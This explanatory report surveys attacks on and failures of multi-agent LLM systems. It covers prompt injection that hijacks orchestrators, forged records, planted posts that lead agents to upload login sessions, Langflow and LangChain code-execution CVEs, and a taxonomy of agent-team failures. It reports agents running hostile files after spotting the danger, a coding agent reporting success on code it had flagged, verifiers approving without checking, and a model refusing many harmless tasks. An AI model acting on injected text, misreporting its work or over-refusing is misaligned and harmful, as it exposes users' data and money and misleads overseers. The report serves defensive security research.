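In several runs, an agent recognized the danger but the system ran the code anyway. One CrewAI orchestrator reasoned that executing the file might be unsafe and looked for a safe way to read it. It created a dummy file and practiced on that, noticed that this was not the file the user wanted, then returned to the hostile file and executed it.

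In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious program, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In some CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to be run.

Triedman and colleagues describe these as individual cases and give no rate for them, but the cases show why one agent's refusal is a weak safeguard in a multi-agent system. The orchestrator treats the refusal as another failed step and looks for a different way to finish the job. To enforce the refusal, ordinary code would have to end the task or withdraw the tool.

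Agents can execute a hostile file that no user asked them to open. One team of AutoGen agents finished describing a harmless document, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and executed it.

### Is one framework safer than another?

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (December 2025), Nguyen and Husain built a university information system with seven specialized agents in both AutoGen and CrewAI. They tried 13 attacks on each version with each of five models, 130 cases in all. The AutoGen version refused 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%), and the CrewAI version refused 20 of 65 (30.8%).

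| Model | Refused on AutoGen | Refused on CrewAI | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 8 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 38.5% |
| Grok 2 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 38.5% |

The test was too small to rank the models. Each attack ran once per model and framework, giving 26 cases per model, and the best model, Nova Pro, refused only two more attacks than the worst, Grok 2. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 29% to 65% for Nova Pro and about 22% to 57% for Grok 2, so repeating the test could easily reverse their order.

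The difference between the frameworks is harder to dismiss. The two versions differed on 14 combinations of attack and model, and in all 14 AutoGen's version refused while CrewAI's did not. If each disagreement were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 16,000 tries. But the cases are not independent, since ten come from Grok 2 and Nova Pro, and nine involve similar requests for the agents' names, instructions or tools. Across the other three models, 21 of 39 attacks succeeded on AutoGen and 25 of 39 on CrewAI.

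The test also provides little evidence about hostile content, because only one of the 13 attacks hid its instructions in content that an agent would read. That attack succeeded with one model out of five on AutoGen and two out of five on CrewAI. Another of the 13 was a baseline request for legitimate student data. In two of the attacks counted as successful against Grok 2 on CrewAI, the model made up the output and had not read anything secret.

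Nguyen and Husain attribute AutoGen's better result to its explicit handoffs, which give each agent a chance to refuse, and to its sharing of the full conversation history with every agent. They did not test either explanation separately. CrewAI's version used a central orchestrator, so the comparison is between topologies as much as frameworks. In the 2025 web attack, the order was mostly reversed. With GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded in 43% of runs on CrewAI and at least 88% on AutoGen.

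Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in CrewAI and AutoGen, with identical instructions, models and tools, and tried nine attacks on both. According to its report, updated in May 2025, most of the weaknesses appeared in both versions and came from insecure design, misconfiguration or unsafe tools.

The examples support this. One tool returned any customer's transaction to anyone who supplied its number, so an attacker needed no injection. A web reader could reach private servers on the company's network, and a folder shared with the code-running tool could contain passwords. A developer could make any of these mistakes in either framework. Unit 42 reports no success rates, and its employer sells products against such attacks. But Unit 42's diagnosis fits Nguyen and Husain's data at least as well as a ranking of frameworks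 does.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A self-replicating prompt is an injection that also makes the agent copy the hostile text into its output, where the next agent reads it and does the same. According to Triedman and colleagues, Lee and Tiwari found that such prompts got teams running GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues spread one through a simulated company's mail assistants, and the results depended on the model and on how each assistant retrieved old messages.

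Agents do not automatically repeat what another agent writes. In a small test reported in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent in a group chat revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it. Control-flow hijacking does not require this repetition, because a single report to the orchestrator can be enough.

### What has changed with newer models

The models in the 2025 tests are obsolete, but some later work still uses models from that generation. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Newer models have clearly improved in one respect. In tests, explicit instructions hidden in content now rarely work on the best of them.

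*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It divided the tools in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, among an orchestrator and two to four specialized agents. Each model faced 949 attack cases. Without added defenses, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, so its low attack success rate may partly reflect a general reluctance to act in that environment.

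Testing models against a fixed set of attacks underestimates what a persistent person can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate matters when an agent reads a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone, because an attacker can keep trying.

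Hostile content that looks like ordinary information is still a problem. The closest recent equivalent of the 2025 attack is an experiment in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026). They built a single agent and a team in CrewAI with the same tools and asked each to buy a product. The checkout page returned an error, and a planted forum post said to fix it by uploading the user's login session to an attacker's website. In the team, one agent found the post and another uploaded the session file on its advice.

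| Model | Single agent leaked the session | Team leaked the session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |

Each figure pools 36 runs under three conditions. The user's request told the agents to look for fixes online and apply them, which made the attack easier. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 almost always resisted when one agent could see the whole task, but usually failed to resist when several agents shared it. In 22 of the 26 failed attacks on GPT teams that the researchers examined, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, so GPT-5.2's better result as a team is not evidence of caution.

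Malla and Siby also found an attack that works only on teams of agents. One hostile website prompted an agent to reveal its role, and a second used the answer to make a teammate hand the task back to that agent. CrewAI could not resolve the circular delegation, so the run crashed. This happened in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 never reached the second site, though in most conditions it had already revealed its role to the first.

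### A careful orchestrator with a careless reader

Developers often give routine reading to a cheaper model. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how this affects security in two widely used coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked each product 180 questions about a fictional archive that held the correct record and at least one forgery. Each forgery was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The orchestrator either read the files itself or had to send a weaker model to read them.

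| Product and forgery | Wrong answers, orchestrator reads | Wrong answers, weaker agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 of 180 | 128 of 180 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 of 180 | 122 of 180 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 of 180 | 180 of 180 |

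Both products resisted explicit instructions in the files. The forgeries worked because they contained no instructions and looked like records. For the archivist's note, the errors nearly disappeared when the agent that read the files was as strong as the orchestrator, so delegation alone did not cause them.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the orchestrators made almost no errors when they searched the archive themselves is true for only some of the forgeries. The correction notice fooled Codex's orchestrator in 172 of 180 cases when it did its own searching, so delegating the search to a weaker agent could hardly add more errors.

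When Claude Code's orchestrator opened the five forged documents itself, it noticed the missing reference in all 180 cases. The weaker agent's report mentioned the problem in only 96. Even when the report mentioned it, the orchestrator accepted the forgery 21 times, so better summaries would not have prevented every error. The harm in this experiment was a wrong answer rather than a stolen file, but a wrong bank account would be serious for the invoice team.

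An attack that steals data follows the same pattern. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in a public database table. When a user with access to private records asked a harmless question, the database agent retrieved employees' social security numbers, and the orchestrator told a mail agent to send them to the attacker. Access control didn't prevent the leak because the request ran with the legitimate user's rights.

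Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack in the main test. But when it was the orchestrator and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, one attack succeeded for every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the hostile instruction in a way that hid its purpose. With the roles reversed, every attack failed in four of six settings, and attacks succeeded at most once in 84 queries in the others. For the invoice team, this suggests that using a cheaper model for the mail reader is a bad idea.

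### Separating data from instructions

If a model can't reliably recognize hostile text, the system has to limit what the text can cause. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes constraining an agent that has taken in untrusted input so that the input can't trigger any consequential action.

CaMeL, a design for single agents, comes close to this by dividing the work between two models. A planner sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call. A second model processes the untrusted material but has no tools. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), this design stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo.

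Protecting every agent this way does not fully protect a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

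Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two parts. One holds the instruction, which the program rejects if any of it came from a tool's output. The other holds the data, which the receiving agent's planner cannot read. In the invoice team, the orchestrator would send "pay the attached amount to the attached account" in the first part and the figures in the second.

On average across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without a defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the benefit therefore came from protecting the individual agents. But on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the task success rate by about 25 percentage points on average, and by about 14 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

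Most of this loss occurs because the planner fixes the program before seeing any data. If a file turns out to be missing, the agent cannot add a step that wasn't in the program. The design blocks control-flow hijacking by removing much of the flexibility that the attack exploits, so some of the loss is probably unavoidable. A company using GPT-5.5, which already resisted every attack in the benchmark, would be accepting this loss for protection against attacks outside the benchmark.

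Multi-CaMeL works only where each agent takes instructions from a single parent, not in peer-to-peer teams or teams with shared state. Its program can also miss some indirect ways in which data influences an instruction. It keeps false data from becoming an instruction, but it doesn't check whether the data is true. A forged bank account would pass through the data part of the message and into the payment unless a separate policy checked it. CaMeL supports such policies, but the tests didn't use any.

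### Fixing the sequence and isolating execution

A developer can also decide in advance which agents may run after which others. ControlValve, a defense from 2025, does this for each task. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a model draws up a graph of permitted steps and a set of rules for each step before the system reads anything untrusted. Ordinary code then checks every action against the graph, and a model judges whether the action obeys the rules. If the first model writes rules that are too loose, they stay too loose for the whole task.

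A fixed sequence of agents protects a system only if it leaves out agents that the task doesn't need. AutoGen's Round Robin orchestrator used a fixed order, but the web attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs because the agent that runs code got a turn in every round. Processing an invoice never requires executing an attachment, so a company can exclude that step without losing much. For open-ended research, an equally strict sequence would block useful work. The CaMeL results are the best available measure of this trade-off, since those agents also follow a plan fixed in advance.

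Isolating execution limits the damage from a successful attack. In Lazer and colleagues' tests, a sandbox kept OpenClaw inside its assigned folder. But a sandbox does not protect the data that a team of agents needs for its work. Triedman and colleagues tested attacks meant to make CrewAI teams collect personal information and send it to an attacker, which does not require escaping a container. The attacks succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and the source of the attack.

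Network access matters for the same reason. In the penetration test, Grok 2 on CrewAI wrote and ran code to request credentials from Google's cloud, and the attack failed only because the researchers were not hosting the system there. Unit 42 recommends that developers block internal addresses, allow only the outside domains a task needs, and share as few folders as possible with the container, but it reports no measurements of how well this works. Someone also has to maintain the list of permitted domains, and a legitimate task fails if a domain it needs is missing.

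### Warnings and second looks

Telling agents to be careful is easy, but the results vary widely. When Malla and Siby added safety instructions, the team running Sonnet 4.6 stopped leaking login sessions entirely, while the GPT-5.2 team hardly changed. Making the agents write out a plan first did not reliably help. With GPT-5.2, it raised the team's leak rate from 33% to 75%, though each figure comes from only 12 runs.

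Wang and Mannby had more success against forged records. Delegated reading led to 15 wrong answers out of 40. Requiring the reader to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the archive might be unreliable reduced it to 1. When the orchestrator read the record itself, there were none. The samples are too small to show which measure is best. A second reading by a stronger model also offsets some of the savings from using a cheap one.

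This advice is compatible with CaMeL, which keeps the planner away from untrusted material, if the strong model that checks the original has no tools and cannot choose the next step. In the invoice team, the reviewer would check the original invoice instead of comparing the ledger with the extract, and code would approve payments only to accounts in the company's own supplier records.

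## What happens when the framework's own code has a flaw?

Most of the attacks described so far succeed only if a model acts on hostile text. A flaw in the framework's own code can let an attacker bypass the model by sending a request straight to the program that runs the agents. The program executes the request before any model reads it, so a better model or a stricter prompt does not prevent the attack.

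Suppose the company runs its invoice team on Langflow, an open-source tool for building agent workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. Unlike LangChain, which is a library inside a program, Langflow usually runs as a server that people reach through a browser. The server holds the key for the model provider, the passwords for the mailbox and the ledger, and the credential for the bank. It also runs Python so that users can write their own steps. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by the cloud-security company Sysdig, describes Langflow servers as configured with database connections and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud.

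An attacker who can run one command on such a server may be able to read all of these, regardless of which tools each agent is allowed to use. The mail reader has no payment tool, but if its code runs in the same process as the bookkeeper's, any code in that process can read the bank credential. Splitting the job among agents protects the credential if the mail reader is misled, but not if the server they share has a flaw.

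Most of the serious flaws come from a few mistakes that programmers have known about for decades. A server answers a request without checking who sent it, runs text it has received as if it were code, or rebuilds saved objects in a way that can run code hidden in them. Agent frameworks are especially prone to running received text as code, because running code written by users or models is often part of the product.

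### A login check that a default setting undid

Each publicly recorded flaw has a CVE number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10, where 9 or more counts as critical. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers have used. The table lists the main Langflow flaws of 2026, all of which an attacker can exploit without an account.

| Flaw | What a stranger could do | Severity | Versions | Made public | Known attacks |
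|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0768 | Run code through the code checker | 9.8 | Up to 1.4.2 | January 9 | From August 29 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code through a public workflow | 9.3 | Before 1.9.0 | March 17 | From March 18 |
| CVE-2026-9103 | Obtain an administrator's token | 9.8 | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | July 2 | As a step in CVE-2026-9198 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Obtain the token, then run code | 9.8 | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | July 2 | In CISA's catalog since August 4 |
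| CVE-2026-93680 | Bypass the login | 9.8 | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | October 28 | None reported by November 3 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Run code | 9.8 | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | October 28 | None reported by November 3 |

Several security flaws in Langflow involve one function, which checks whether the Python code for a custom step is valid. Python evaluates some parts of a function, such as its default values, when the function is defined. Langflow's checker executed the definition, so code hidden in those parts ran even though nobody had called the function. In 2025, attackers exploited this on servers that accepted code from anyone (CVE-2025-3248), and Langflow's developers responded by requiring a login.

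Langflow came with automatic login switched on, which is convenient for one developer on a laptop but defeats the purpose of requiring a login. *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), a bulletin from IBM, which now owns Langflow, reports that the server gave anyone who could reach it a token with full administrative rights for 365 days. Loose browser settings also let a malicious website steal such a token from a visitor. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) describes how an attacker could then use the token to send code to Langflow's code checker. Version 1.10.1 fixed both flaws.

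Langflow's ready-made Python interpreter step had a similar problem. Its developers meant to restrict it to listed modules, by default only `math`. But Python adds its built-in functions unless a program explicitly removes them, and code can use these functions to import any other module. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* explains that automatic login again let strangers use the flaw to run commands on the server.

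Langflow's vendor turned automatic login on by default for everyone who never looked at the setting, and IBM classified the result as a flaw in Langflow. People who left it on and put the server on the internet also made a mistake, as the setting's description in the code warns that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". Automatic login was still on by default in version 1.12.8, released on October 22, sixteen weeks after the July bulletins. Version 1.13.0, released the same day, switched it off.

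### How quickly attackers arrive

CVE-2026-33017 is a flaw in a Langflow feature that lets users publish workflows for visitors to run without logging in. According to the official record, MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), a visitor's request could include a new definition of the workflow, which the server used in place of the stored one. The definition could contain Python, which the server executed without a sandbox. Requiring a login would have defeated the purpose of the feature, so the mistake was to let visitors supply the definition.

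Langflow's developers published their advisory on the evening of March 17, 2026. Sysdig put vulnerable decoy servers online within hours and recorded the first attack about 20 hours after publication. No exploit code was public on GitHub at that point, but the advisory named the vulnerable address and explained how the flaw worked. The first wave of requests only tested whether the servers would run a command. One later attacker copied a server's environment variables and configuration files, which usually hold access keys.

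The official record appeared on March 20, about a day and a half after the first attack. CISA added the flaw to its catalog on March 25 and set a deadline of April 8, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). A company that waited for either notice would have responded after the attacks began. Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days.

Sysdig's evidence comes from decoys, so it doesn't show how many real companies lost data. The attacks came from six internet addresses, but four sent identical code and the other two delivered stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. Sysdig also sells the kind of detection software it recommends. CISA's listing supports Sysdig's central claim that attackers were using the flaw.

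Attackers took much longer to target CVE-2026-0768. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found it in the code checker and reported it in July 2025. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* says that it affects all versions up to 1.4.2, although GCVE's copy of the official record lists only 1.4.2. Attacks began on August 29, 2026, more than seven months after the flaw became public. Langflow had reached version 1.11 by then, so the attackers were looking for servers that were long out of date. Within days, decoys run by the security company VulnCheck had recorded more than 360 attempts, many of them searches for secret keys.

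*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, describes what two intruders did on VulnCheck's decoys. One entered a server with automatic login eight days after it went online, and later ran a program that collected credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds. The other used the old flaw in the code checker, installed a cryptocurrency miner, switched off the machine's audit log and began scanning for other targets. An intrusion like this might leave nothing in the trace of the invoice team's agents, because the intruder doesn't have to use an agent.

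Patching alone is too slow when an attack can follow an advisory within a day. Sysdig recommends placing a firewall or a separate login in front of the server. Cornelißen's *Langflow* (2026) advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to treat the keys stored there as stolen and replace them. Encrypting those keys on the same machine may help less than it seems to. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* reports that Langflow used a random-number generator not designed for security to derive encryption keys from short secrets.

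The invoice company could also move the bank credential and the payment checks to a separate service. An attacker who controlled the Langflow server could still read the mail and the ledger, but could request only payments that passed those checks.

### The October disclosures

IBM's bulletin of October 28, 2026 covered two more critical flaws in every Langflow release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. CVE-2026-93680 let attackers bypass the login, and CVE-2026-110186 let them run code without logging in. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that upgrading to version 1.13.0 was the only fix and that IBM offered no workaround.

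IBM attributed one of the bulletin's four flaws to an incomplete fix for automatic login. That description best fits CVE-2026-93680, but The Hacker News doesn't say which CVE number it belongs to, and IBM did not say whether turning off automatic login protects a server. IBM said another flaw allows code execution through the listing of tools that Langflow offers over MCP.

Neither flaw was in CISA's catalog on October 30, and Cornelißen knew of no attacks as of November 3. A module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and attacking systems, already exploited the login bypass. The module lists a server's tools without an account but doesn't run code. Its author gives a narrower range of affected versions, 1.5.0 to 1.11.4.

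On December 3, Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) listed a flaw with a severity of 8.8 that also affects version 1.13.0. The flaw mixes up the storage areas of users and workflows, so someone with an account may read or change others' data. Intruder advises moving to version 1.13.1 or later.

### When model output or saved data becomes code

Some flaws combine an ordinary software mistake with misplaced trust in a model. Langflow includes an assistant that writes new workflow steps in Python and shows them to the user for approval. *CVE-2026-9196* (2026), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, records that versions up to 1.10.3 validated the model's code by running it on the server before the user had approved it. The code could therefore have opened files or sent data out before approval. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1, and attackers needed an account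 to exploit it. One of the October flaws, CVE-2026-110193, concerns the same assistant, so the July and August releases had not made it safe.

LangChain's component for arithmetic, LLMMathChain, asked a model to turn a question into Python and then ran the code. A question could therefore be worded to make the model write some other program, which LangChain would also run. This flaw, CVE-2023-29374, affects versions up to 0.0.131 and has a severity of 9.8 out of 10. PALChain, a component for word problems, had the same flaw (CVE-2023-36258). LangChain's developers added a filter for dangerous code, but it did not block one of Python's import functions, and that gap was recorded as CVE-2023-44467 in October 2023.

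The LangChain flaw of December 2025, CVE-2025-68664 (severity 9.3), is harder to spot. When LangChain saves one of its objects as text, it adds a reserved key, `lc`, so that the loading function knows to rebuild the object. The saving functions did not escape this key when it appeared in ordinary data. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to make a model include data with the `lc` key in certain fields of its reply. If the application later saved and reloaded the reply, LangChain treated the attacker's data as one of its own objects.

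In this case, ordinary code failed to keep data separate from metadata. An attacker could make the loading function read secrets from the server's environment, which was enabled by default, or create objects of permitted types with settings the attacker chose. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of LangChain's core library neutralize the key, restrict which objects the function can create, and no longer read secrets by default.

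Saved state poses a related risk, because a program has to rebuild its objects from it when it resumes. Python's standard format for this, pickle, stores rebuilding instructions that can call almost any function. According to GCVE's entry on CVE-2026-8476, Langflow's disk cache loaded pickle files without checking where they came from, so an attacker who could influence the cache could take over the server.

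LangGraph's checkpoints do not normally use pickle, but they have had similar flaws. Before version 3.0, the checkpoint library switched to an older format when it encountered certain invalid characters, and loading that format could run code (CVE-2025-64439). Another flaw, from March 2026, affects the usual format in LangGraph up to version 1.0.9 (CVE-2026-28277). Someone who could write to the checkpoint database could plant data that ran code when the workflow resumed. The severity is only medium because the attacker must already have access to the database. But if the invoice company let a backup service write to that database, an attacker who broke into the backup service could also run code on the server that makes payments.

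Other frameworks have had comparable flaws. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for Python before version 1.39.4, a search filter evaluated text as Python, so a search term supplied by a model could run as code (CVE-2026-26030). CrewAI's code interpreter was supposed to run code in a container, but when it could not reach the container software, it fell back to a weaker sandbox from which code could escape (CVE-2026-2275). It would have been safer, though less convenient, for the interpreter to stop with an error.

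### What a count of flaws can show

Reiter and colleagues count twelve Langflow flaws that attackers have used, eleven of which joined the list in 2026. Their table predates the attacks on CVE-2026-0768, which bring the total to thirteen. CISA's catalog listed only six on October 30, so a flaw's absence from the catalog is not good evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

The number of recorded flaws also depends on how vendors publish them. On October 29, IBM released records for 29 other Langflow flaws, but that count is weak evidence of how the code changed that week. Popular projects also attract more people who look for flaws. Langflow has about 153,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Sysdig infers from a similar figure that a large number of servers are exposed. That inference is weak because people can star a project without installing it. VulnCheck's scans found hundreds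 of vulnerable servers online. VulnCheck also reports more than 15,000 successful attacks, but these hit its own decoys, and a single attacker can produce thousands.

Comparing frameworks by their CVE totals would be even less reliable. A library such as LangChain has no login page, so developers who build a server around it have to add one. If they forget, their company has the same problem as one running an open Langflow server, but the flaw will probably never receive a CVE number because the program is internal. AutoGen may also receive fewer reports now that Microsoft has stopped developing it, because fewer people examine the code. Academic research does not fill the gap. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a systematic review, found 3.9 papers on attacks for every paper on defenses and a lack of work on code-execution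 flaws.

Repeated failures of the same repair are better evidence than the total number of flaws. Langflow's developers put a login in front of the code checker, but automatic login let strangers past it. They repaired automatic login in July, and in October IBM reported that a repair had been incomplete. Another flaw appeared in August, in a feature open to outsiders. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that strangers could run code through the endpoint where outside agents contact a Langflow agent, if its owner had published it without a login. Closer scrutiny makes such failures more likely to be found, but it doesn't cause them. The repeated failures suggest that the developers were blocking one route of attack at a time while the server kept running submitted Python that could reach its keys.

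## Why do agent teams fail when nobody attacks them?

A team of agents can pay an invoice twice, or never finish processing it, even when there is no attacker and no flaw in the framework's code. The agents may misunderstand one another, or a developer may have connected the steps in a way that can't work. Researchers have used recorded runs to study how agents behave and bug reports to study how developers connect them. The two sets of findings have little overlap.

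### Reading the records of failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) collected traces from seven open-source multi-agent systems. Some, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company in which agents play the manager, the programmer and the tester. Others, such as AG2 (formerly AutoGen) and Magentic-One, are more general. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, though each was tested on a different benchmark.

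Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. Working without a list of expected failures, they noted what went wrong in each run and grouped similar cases until further reading turned up nothing new. The result was MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups.

To find out whether different people would apply the labels in the same way, three experts independently labeled 15 traces in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

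κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts reached 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high. But they had spent about ten hours settling their differences, so outsiders with only the written definitions would probably agree less.

OpenAI's o1 then labeled all 1,642 traces. In a test, it matched the experts on 94% of labels, but two labelers would agree on about 74% by chance because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The model's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. It missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked 17% of the failures it reported. Differences of a point or two in the table below therefore mean little. The examples apply each failure mode to the invoice team.

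| Group | Failure mode | Example in the invoice team | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignores the task's requirements | Books a euro invoice in dollars | 11.8% |
| System design | Ignores its role | The reviewer edits the ledger itself | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeats finished steps | The mail reader extracts the same invoice again | 15.7% |
| System design | Loses the conversation history | The bookkeeper forgets that the reviewer rejected an entry | 2.8% |
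| System design | Doesn't know when to stop | The team keeps checking a paid invoice | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarts the conversation | The orchestrator begins again halfway through | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Doesn't ask for clarification | The bookkeeper guesses which of two similar suppliers is meant | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Drifts from the task | The mail reader starts sorting the mailbox | 7.4% |
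| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholds information | The mail reader leaves out a discount | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignores another agent's input | The bookkeeper ignores the reviewer's correction | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acts against its own reasoning | The bookkeeper works out 1,480 euros and enters 1,840 | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stops too early | The team finishes before anyone has paid | 6.2% |
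| Task verification | Checks nothing or too little | The reviewer checks only that the entry has an amount | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Checks wrongly | The reviewer approves a wrong amount | 9.1% |

System design accounts for about 44% of all the failures found, inter-agent misalignment for 32% and task verification for 24%. These are shares of failures, not of runs, since they add up to 100%. Some later work, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), quotes different figures for the three groups (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%), which come from an earlier set of just over 200 traces.

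The mix of failures also depends on which systems the researchers ran most often. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 supplied 83% of the traces, while three of the other systems supplied only 30 each. A company whose agent team doesn't resemble ChatDev, MetaGPT or AG2 can use the table as a checklist of possible failures, but the table won't reliably predict how often each one will occur.

### Is the team at fault, or the model?

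Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, because many of them come from how a team is organized. Their data offer good support for part of this claim. ChatDev and MetaGPT each attempted the same 100 programming tasks with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the large differences in how they failed must come from the design of the teams. Agents failed to recognize that they had finished in 94 of ChatDev's runs but only 3 of MetaGPT's. MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with 1 for ChatDev.

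The number of failure modes also depended on the model. ChatDev had about three per run with Qwen2.5-Coder and about eight with CodeLlama 7B, a much smaller and older model.

MAST's group names also overstate how much teamwork contributes to failures. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model can ignore a task's requirements in any design, yet they classify this failure as a system design issue. The largest failure mode under inter-agent misalignment is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which involves only one agent. Without it, that group shrinks from 32% of failures to 19%. The dataset has no runs of a single agent attempting the same tasks, so it can't show how many of these failures a company would avoid by using one agent.

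Some failures do require two agents. In one run, a supervisor agent had to log in to a phone service through an agent that specialized in it. The phone agent had the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't request it. The logins kept failing, although neither agent had written anything false.

MAST describes teams whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that have separate owners and keep their own records. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur among these agents. They can also fail in ways that have no counterpart in MAST, for example when one agent never discovers that another has the ability it needs.

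### What redesign fixed

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. They rewrote the prompts, then changed the topology, and measured how many tasks each version solved.

| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
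| ChatDev, standard coding exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

In AG2, the new topology replaced a pair of agents with a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. This helped with GPT-4o, but the gain with GPT-4 was too small to distinguish from chance. Each configuration attempted 200 exercises six times, so these are the more reliable results.

In ChatDev, one agent had been ending discussions before its superior agreed. The new prompts let only the superior end them. The new topology sent the program back for revision until the agent playing the technical director confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or until a fixed number of rounds had passed. The gain of 15.6 percentage points means that ChatDev completed 13 of 32 programs instead of 8, a difference that chance could explain. The other 19 programs still failed.

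Many of the verifiers that Cemri and colleagues observed made only superficial checks, even when prompted to be thorough. One ChatDev team approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. A second reviewer that also checked only whether the code compiled would have approved it too. The invoice team's reviewer has the same weakness because it never opens the original invoice.

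### Do newer models fail in the same way?

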